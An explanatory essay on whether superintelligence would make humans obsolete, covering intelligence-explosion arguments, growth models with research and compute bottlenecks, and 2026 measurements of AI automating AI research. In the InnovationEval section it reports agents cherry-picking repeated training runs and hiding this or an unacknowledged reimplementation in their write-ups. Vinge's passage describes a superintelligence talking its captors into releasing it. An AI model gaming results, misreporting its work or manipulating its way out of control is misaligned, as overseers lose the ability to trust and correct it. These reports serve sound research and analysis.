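# Whether superintelligence would make humans obsolete, and what that means for human welfare

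## What it would mean for humans to become obsolete

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each improved system does that research better than the last, so ability climbs quickly. Some people who take this prospect seriously say it would make humans obsolete.

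Something is obsolete only for a particular purpose. Candles are obsolete for lighting offices but still sell well for birthday cakes. Writers on AI often don't name the purpose, and "obsolete" then comes to suggest extinction. Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) has a subtitle about humans as "an endangered species". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) asks about obsolescence and then analyses the risk of extinction. Obsolescence and extinction are separate misfortunes. People could lose every job they have and still live in comfort, and bees could die out while every orchard still depended on them.

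### The last invention

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought that such machines would design all the machines that came after the first one.

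1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than people are. Since people designed it, it could design something better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, so the process repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

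Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He omitted this condition when he restated the conclusion at the end of his paper, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane left it out of their summary sixty years later.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats people at everything intellectual, so it would by definition beat them at designing machines. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and whether the improvements would come fast enough to be called an "explosion". Good offered little support for the speed beyond the word "unquestionably", and only a guess about feasibility. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make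 human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intellect were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, which did not happen.

A machine that could design a better one would not necessarily do so. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses for fear of losing its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself bit by bit with new equipment until nobody recognised it.

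Later versions of the argument divide it into stages. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* describes each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website IEET that Chalmers would not define the stages, labelled AI, AI+ and AI++. The complaint matters here because a machine that was excellent at AI research could start an intelligence explosion even if it was hopeless at comforting the bereaved. People might stop contributing to AI research long before machines surpassed them at everything else.

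### From inventing to everything else

"The last invention that man need ever make" means that people would no longer have to invent things. Someone who hires a gardener no longer has to mow the lawn but still owns the garden. The four steps above don't show that people would be unneeded for other purposes, and the condition about docility assumes that they remain in charge, with the machine inventing on their behalf.

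In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined a $100 million machine that could design a better one. After the resulting "explosion", machines would handle all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Good thought the machines would determine whether the outcome was utopia or extermination, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes. Another writer had put Keynes's value at £100,000 million or more. In the same discussion, Good raised "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant", but did not say what it would be redundant for.

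Extending the claim from invention to work in general requires another premise, because much work is physical. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could already play chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, while no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. He forecast that robots would catch up over four generations, each lasting about a decade, progressing from the brainpower of a reptile to that of a human by 2040, and would then design their own successors. He thought such machines might prove a worthy successor to humanity.

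In Moravec's account, robots would take over farming and manufacturing, and nearly all humans would end up entertaining other humans for pay. That arrangement would run short of money, because robots would not pay for entertainment and fewer and fewer people would earn industrial wages. Voters would respond by taxing the robot companies and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Moravec called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". People would do no necessary work, but they would remain the customers whom every company competes to please, and they would keep the vote, "one of the very few advantages humans retain".

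In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) drew a darker conclusion from the same starting point. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He quoted Good's argument, including its condition, but objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. If that is right, the machine's inventions need not be for people.

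The rabbit analogy is weaker than it looks, because people who build a machine can at least try to shape what it wants, while rabbits neither designed humans nor had any say in what humans want. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and that competition would favour machines without such rules. Moravec, by contrast, thought engineers could build a robot to enjoy its servitude. Both writers expected machines to surpass people completely. Their disagreement about what would become of people was over control, and had little to do with how much work would be left for humans.

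### Needed for what?

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used, and argues that it is relative to some goal or standard. It is also comparative. The "human computers" who once did arithmetic for scientific and military research became obsolete, though their skills had not declined, because electronic computers improved and employers came to expect more than any person could do. Danaher distinguishes improvement in rivals from a decline in someone's own abilities and from a change in what society wants, as when a priest's congregation loses its faith. A superintelligence would be an extreme case of an improving rival.

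People might become unneeded for at least four purposes, and they need not all go together:

- **Improving AI.** This is the purpose that Good's argument concerns.
- **Maintaining its physical basis.** Computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and the mines and factories behind them.
- **Producing goods.** Food, houses and medical care take labour whether or not any of it serves AI.
- **Holding power.** Rulers have generally relied on large numbers of people to fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. Vinge passes on a grim remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently advanced technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

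Machines could run AI research without help while human crews still repaired the power lines. An infant king holds an office and produces nothing.

None of these purposes includes being the person things are done for. A hospital could replace every doctor and nurse with machines and still do its job, but it would have no job without patients, because it exists to treat them. People who ask whether the future will need humans are often thinking only about the work humans do, and overlook that the work is done for humans.

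Danaher considers a similar objection, that humans do not serve purposes and so cannot be obsolete. The objection fails for particular skills, since the human computers did lose their usefulness to automation. Danaher takes it more seriously for humans in general, because people keep finding new activities and value some of them, such as games and friendship, for their own sake. Danaher therefore doubts that general obsolescence is possible in principle, but allows that a society built around paid work might fail to adapt and leave some people with no role in practice. This seems right about whether life could still be worth living. It is less reassuring about bargaining power, because a purpose that people invent for themselves gives nobody else a reason to depend on them.

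### Work, stock and permission

Dependence on people comes in different forms too, and a person's bargaining position varies a great deal between them.

The most familiar kind of dependence is on people's continuing work. Someone has to keep replacing failed parts or checking results, and the process would stop if everyone stayed home.

AI may also depend on knowledge and data that people have already produced. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn as a child does, through reward and punishment from a human instructor. He thought it would need ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. But AI's dependence on past human work gives living people little influence over the future, just as geometry still depends on Euclid's work without needing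 anything more from him.

Finally, permission covers money, law and consent. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each, and doubted that more than about £100 million would be available. The project lacked a funder willing to pay that much. Similarly, a landowner who must sign before a factory can be built can stop the project without doing any of the construction.

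How long permission lasts depends on whether anyone can enforce a refusal. In Moravec's future, companies without human staff obey human law because engineers have written it into their software. Companies that lose touch with Earth and its taxes alter themselves as they please, and the law gradually stops mattering to them. Vinge doubted that physical confinement would work even on Earth. He argued that a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would probably, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

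### The champion, the horse and the owner

A machine matches people at a task when it does the task as well as they do. It outcompetes them when a buyer comparing price and quality would choose the machine. People can still be needed after machines outcompete them, just as patients still need the second-best surgeon in the country when the best is fully booked. People are unneeded for a purpose only when it would be served at least as well without them. Calling people worthless could mean that they are of no use to others, or that they have no moral status, meaning that their interests do not count for their own sake. Showing that people are of no use to others would not by itself show that they lack moral status.

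Alan Turing separated some of these ideas in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his warning that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing was describing people who can still turn off the machines that have surpassed them. Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia*, calls human obsolescence "imminent" but treats it as an opportunity for human flourishing, which would make no sense if "obsolete" meant "worthless".

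A retired chess champion is no longer needed to find the best move, since younger players and a program on any phone can beat the champion. Human tournaments remain popular, as Danaher notes, because people care about the playing, but a retired champion no longer provides that either. Students may still learn from the champion's old games, but they can do so without the champion's help. Nobody concludes from this that it is acceptable to leave the champion without food or medical care.

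The working horse fared worse. Horses were as strong as ever, but tractors gave farmers a cheaper way to pull a plough, and once a horse's labour no longer covered its feed, farmers mostly stopped breeding replacements. Horses had contributed little besides their ongoing work. They owned no land, had no vote, and were not the people farming was meant to benefit, so when the work went, nothing else secured their keep. Losing their economic use did not change whether their pain matters.

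An owner who does no work and lives on a factory's profits is as unneeded for production as a plough horse, since the factory would run just as well without them. The owner's income depends on other people enforcing property law. Moravec thought a majority with votes would not put up with "non-working hereditary capitalists" for long. The pension that replaces them puts the entire population in much the same position as the owner, living on production to which it contributes nothing.

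Neither the owner nor the horse is needed for work, but the owner fares well and the horse does not. The owner has a legal claim and is one of the people for whom the factory runs. Other positions fall between these two. The Futurist (1999), discussing Moravec's later book *Robot*, reports the idea that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. A pet resembles the owner in that it is provided for its own sake and does no necessary work, but it has no say if the household decides to stop keeping it.

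### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

People can also become more valuable to a process shortly before they are no longer needed, and three terms from economics help explain why. Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. A bottleneck is a task whose slowness limits the whole process.

Suppose a man spends three hours a week washing his family's shirts by hand and one hour ironing them. He then buys a washing machine that needs almost no attention. The machine is a substitute for his labour in washing and a complement to his labour in ironing. An hour of his time used to produce a quarter of the week's finished shirts and now produces all of them, so his time is four times as valuable, measured in shirts.

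Suppose a man spends four hours washing and ironing a load of laundry, and ironing takes one of those hours. If a machine takes over the washing, ironing becomes the bottleneck. The man's output can then rise fourfold at most, so an hour of his work can become no more than four times as valuable. Even a machine that washed a thousand times faster would not shorten the hour of ironing.

Then the family switches to shirts that need no ironing. The man's hour of ironing had been the most valuable part of the process, and now it has no use, even though nobody has built a machine that can iron. He was truly important while ironing was the bottleneck, but he couldn't tell from that how long his importance would last.

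Good described a partnership between human and machine in chess. The machine was faster and more accurate, the human was more imaginative, and together they could do better than either alone. Good expected such partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until the first ultraintelligent machine arrived. But he also noticed that a chess master does by routine much of what an amateur needs imagination to do, and a machine can learn those routines.

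## Why the need for human researchers could stop an intelligence explosion

Machines that design better machines might not produce the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because each system could build a better successor while the improvements came more and more slowly. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how fast research gets harder and how much of it still has to wait for people.

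### Harder ideas and more researchers

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of computers. Software with an S of 2 does twice as much as software with an S of 1. For a research team of fixed size, a simple model from economics is

rate of software progress = S^(1 − β)

where β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, progress would be proportional to S, and software would double at regular intervals. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year. Going from 1 to 2 might take one year, from 2 to 4 two years, and from 4 to 8 four years. Any β above 0 makes each doubling take longer than the last, so there is no explosion while the same people do the research.

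Now suppose AI does the research. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the right-hand side gains another factor of S and becomes S^(2 − β). With β at 1, software now doubles at regular intervals. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. With β at 1.5, each doubling still takes longer than the one before, even without humans slowing the research.

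In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord includes a penalty for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Progress then rises with the number of researchers to the power λ (lambda), which is at most 1, and an explosion requires β to be smaller than λ. Ord suggests calling what this equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion", because the AI researchers become more numerous but don't have to become cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth. Without these gains, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth in this kind of model.

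Nobody knows whether the "returns" to software research are high enough for an intelligence explosion. Returns here means the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simple equation this is 1/β, and an explosion needs it to be above 1. Anson Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2026, describes estimates on both sides of 1.

### More machines but not more people

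Software is only part of what makes AI researchers plentiful. Better chips help, and so does having more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these together in one model. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The symbols are as follows:

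- f_Y is the share of tasks that machines do in producing ordinary goods and services.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares that machines do in research on software, on computer hardware and on technology in general.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in those three kinds of research.
- α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to capital, such as buildings and equipment. A third is a common figure.

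The condition comes from treating the total amount of AI labour as the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the chips and the quality of the software. If that total grows by 10% and machines do half the tasks in software research, research effort there grows by about 5%. Dividing this by β_S gives the eventual improvement in software. The hardware term works the same way. The other two terms cover the extra output that pays for more chips. Output rises because machines do some of the work directly and because general technology improves, and (1 − α) appears because some of the extra output becomes equipment that produces still more. The sum of the terms is the fraction of the original 10% that comes back as new AI labour. If more than 10% comes back, each round is bigger than the last.

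Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A. If machines do the same share f of the tasks wherever they are used, the thresholds are:

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Left-hand side | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | f + f + 5f + 0.48f = 7.48f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | f + 5f = 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |

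Hardware research matters so much because its β is small. Software research alone would only just reach the threshold, and only if f were 100%.

Growth could explode even with people still doing 87% of tasks, because higher output can be used to build more machines but not more people. A company that doubles its revenue can buy twice as many chips, but it can't double the number of chemists in the world. While people do a task, the labour available for it stays roughly the same however rich everyone gets. Once machines do the task, that labour grows along with output, even if each machine is no better than the person it replaced.

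In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all of software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The left-hand side is then about 1.3, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, a date at which the quantities in its equations become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since something would stop the process first. Growth would also accelerate only gradually just above the threshold, so 13% automation would not mean an immediate explosion.

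### One slow task

These thresholds hold only if the tasks left to people don't hold up the rest. Suppose machines do 20% of hardware research and become a thousand times faster at it. In the model, the research as a whole then goes about four times faster, or about sixteen times faster if the machines become a million times faster. But if the tasks have to happen one after another, the research can never go more than 1.25 times faster, because people still take as long as before to do the other 80%.

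Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and each step must wait for the one before. If AI does 90 days of the work 100 times faster and people do the other 10 days' work at their usual speed, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue that one hard-to-speed-up bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. He credits the arithmetic to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

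Like the man doing the ironing, the people in this project are important only while the 10 days of work still require them. If AI takes over half of that work, the project's maximum speedup rises from 10 times to 20, and if it takes over half of the remainder, to 40. If the human share halves every year, the maximum speedup doubles every year. The acceleration might therefore continue as long as the human share keeps shrinking, though it would eventually stop if a fixed amount of work always needed people. This is roughly why Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result, provided automation advances fast enough.

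Even if some research tasks always required people, their share could be too small to prevent a large speedup. If people always had to do 1% of a serial process, it could still run up to 100 times faster, enough to fit a century of research at the old pace into a year. Progress would then slow as ideas kept getting harder to find, but a great deal could have happened by then.

Progress might also come in bursts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system with two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the computing, perfecting that one can cut the total by at most half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better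 at improving algorithms but not much better at other work. People could then become unnecessary in AI research while still being needed nearly everywhere else.

### Experiments need computers

An AI laboratory can also run short of compute, the computing resources used to train and run AI, which researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. Critics of the intelligence explosion idea argue that a large number of brilliant AIs doing research would soon have to wait for the same chips.

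Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the model above, discusses this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Economists use a number, ρ (rho), to describe how well one input can substitute for another. When ρ is below 0, thinking and compute are complements, and if compute is fixed, even unlimited thinking can speed up progress only to a maximum. If the two start out equally important, this maximum is 2 to the power of 1/|ρ| times the starting speed, where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign.

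| ρ | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, an intelligence explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

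Davidson doubts that a figure from manufacturing applies to AI research. The studies look at cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. A laboratory with an enormous amount of cognitive labour would reorganise to save compute, for example by designing better experiments or stopping bad ones early. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

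A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models are useful, and that more efficient software doesn't allow more of them if the biggest models improve too. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for experiments of that size has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and that software progress didn't slow down. This is a good reply, but it shows only that fewer large experiments were enough to sustain the old rate of progress, and an explosion needs a much faster rate.

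A reader's comment on Davidson's essay raises a problem for the whole table. If only one person worked on AI, with all of today's computers, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd. Similarly, if today's researchers had only a single abacus, the formula would imply that modern chips could speed up their work only a few times. The maximum speedup therefore depends heavily on whether thinking or compute is scarcer at the start, and the table assumes that they are balanced. If thinking is scarcer today, the true maximum is higher than the table suggests, and if compute is scarcer, it is lower.

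Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives another reason that limited compute could slow progress. Some innovations help more as models get larger. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones with more hardware. If so, AI researchers limited to today's hardware would achieve less than past progress suggests. Ho acknowledges that much of the progress may have come from better data instead, and that AI might find ideas that work well without larger training runs.

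Davidson and Ho disagree, but their forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a software gain of that size in a year. Better data on ρ would help, but Cunningham and colleagues say an attempt to estimate it for AI research was inconclusive.

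If a shortage of compute stops an explosion, that is no reason to keep human researchers, because an extra researcher, human or AI, adds little when chips are scarce. The shortage can also ease as AI companies earn more revenue and buy more compute. The larger model includes this feedback loop, but it is slower than improving software because it requires building chip factories.

### A million researchers at once

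Giving a thousand people one page each of a novel won't help them follow the plot faster than a single reader, and research has some of the same difficulty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that the usual models put no limit on how much progress a large enough team can make at once. He gives the example of engineers trying to reduce the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

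Trammell therefore adds the ability to divide and recombine research as a separate ingredient, which also has to improve. If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead as before. If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers, but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever. Nobody has measured which of these cases applies to AI research.

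AI researchers may be easier to organise than people, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large but finite one-time gain. However, copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

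Ord shows that there is no singularity if every round of the feedback loop takes at least some fixed time, however much each system improves on the last. For a singularity, the length of the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But the time needed for training runs and chip production can't keep shrinking like that indefinitely.

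A minimum time per round would prevent capability from ever becoming infinite, but capability could still grow very quickly. If each round took six months and each system were ten times as capable as the last, capability would be a million times higher after three years. That growth is exponential, and if the improvement factor rose with each round, growth would be faster than exponential but there would still be no singularity. Ord calls this combination the default once a model includes separate rounds. People could also impose a minimum time per round. The possible restrictions Ord mentions include enforced pauses and limits on monthly gains in capability. If every new system had to wait a month for human approval, people would slow the process down even if they weren't needed for any of the research.

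### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad's more general complaint is that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, since it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond human intelligence, and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match. Chalmers, for example, argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what gets designed, and compared Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

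He also warns against extrapolating from past growth. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, because people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Machines don't have that weakness, but the failed forecast shows that a feedback loop can break at a step nobody was worried about.

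Thorstad's central argument is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and says the difficulty comes from the pond, so it would remain if AI did the fishing. His main example is that the research effort needed to keep doubling computer chip capacity every two years rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

His figures support the other side better than he suggests. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, and it produced about 21 doublings of capacity. Four divided by 21 is roughly 0.2, which is the value of β_H in the model above. Each doubling of capacity therefore took only about 15% more effort than the last. If machines did 20% of the research, and tasks didn't block each other, doubling the amount of AI labour would supply that extra 15%. If machines did a larger share, effort would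 grow faster than the difficulty. A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can accelerate even when every doubling is harder than the last, because it also depends on how many researchers there are.

Thorstad's case is stronger for intelligence itself. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This undermines any argument that moves directly from more computing to more intelligence. It is a weaker objection to a labour explosion, which needs only more AI workers of the same ability. But a very large number of competent researchers is not yet a superintelligence,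 and Ord agrees that growth in intelligence itself still needs to be modelled.

In the discussion below the forum post, another reader asked why the growth would have to be "sustained". The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader thought the break would come when humans stopped being the smartest agents, however growth continued afterwards. The reader's test is closer to the right one for judging whether AI research needs people. Machines could take over all of the research and then improve slowly because β was too high, in which case human researchers would have no jobs even though there was no explosion.

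Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on general ability. They estimate that a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. It has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could pass 15% in the near future.

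## How much AI research still depends on people

Cunningham and colleagues based their 9% figure on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, but engineering is only part of AI research. Somebody also has to choose the questions, drop the ideas that aren't working and decide when a result is good enough to build on. Several studies in 2026 examined how much of this work AI can do without people.

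### What the job consists of

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers includes "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything anyone does at an AI company. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch's researchers rated how far current AI automates each task.

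| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | People, who occasionally find AI convenient for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | People, with AI speeding up parts of the task |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve |
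| 5 | AI, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch's researchers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A count of automated tasks can also mislead, because one slow task can hold up all the others. Some tasks might disappear before anyone automates them. For example, people write memos to tell each other what they have found, but AI systems might share their findings differently.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the scale to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measurement as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks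 from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings.

"Led" here means a rating of 4, so people still supervised and approved the work. More than 90% of the work was rated at least 3, and none was rated 5. In roughly two-thirds of the work, then, AI did large chunks while people made the decisions. These ratings are open to doubt because Claude was rating Claude's work, and because the written records it relied on may miss decisions people made in conversation. These problems are less likely to explain the rise since February, as long as the rating standard stayed the same.

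OpenAI's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. One team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, and other teams report that fewer people come to theirs.

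High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because cancelling a project takes one sentence while writing its code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

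These accounts come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Outsiders can still test an agent by giving it a research task.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the main research questions of two unpublished papers, a method they call shadow evaluation. The researchers who had written each paper wrote down its question for the agent, which could not look up the answer because neither paper was public. They then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, the leading AI conference to which they had submitted their own.

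One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The alarm had to go off only when the data had changed enough to make the predictions worse. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of rented chips.

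The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and typeset the papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors rated the personality paper 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both sets of authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned good ideas after small, poorly designed tests. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, decided that no approach of the kind could work, and held to that conclusion for the remaining 110 hours. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example"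 fallacy, which means drawing a general conclusion from a few cases.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, whereas a graduate student with a rejected draft and both money and days left would probably have started again.

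The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To check that they hadn't chosen a poor set-up, they ran the alarm question again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent its entire model budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways, though it found real data where the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes.

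People supplied the question in every run, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can find a question worth spending six days on.

### Fishing for a better score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can invent something that people have recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They had to devise a new method of post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, and beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was too recent for either model to have seen.

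On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it slowed training, and for the same training time it achieved 15%. Its gains seem to come from copying older techniques. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, whose results vary a little by chance, and keeping the good ones. Fable described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A laboratory that used these agents would need people to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

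SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the agents struggled partly with making an idea work once they had it.

The results for the Fable models may understate what Anthropic's technology can do. Kirgis and colleagues say they couldn't test the company's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch's test, Sol's 15% is the fairer measure of what AI could do at the time.

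### Where agents beat researchers

In an experiment at Anthropic, AI did much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear and giving in to requests designed to get around safety rules. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score and look at what the other agents had tried.

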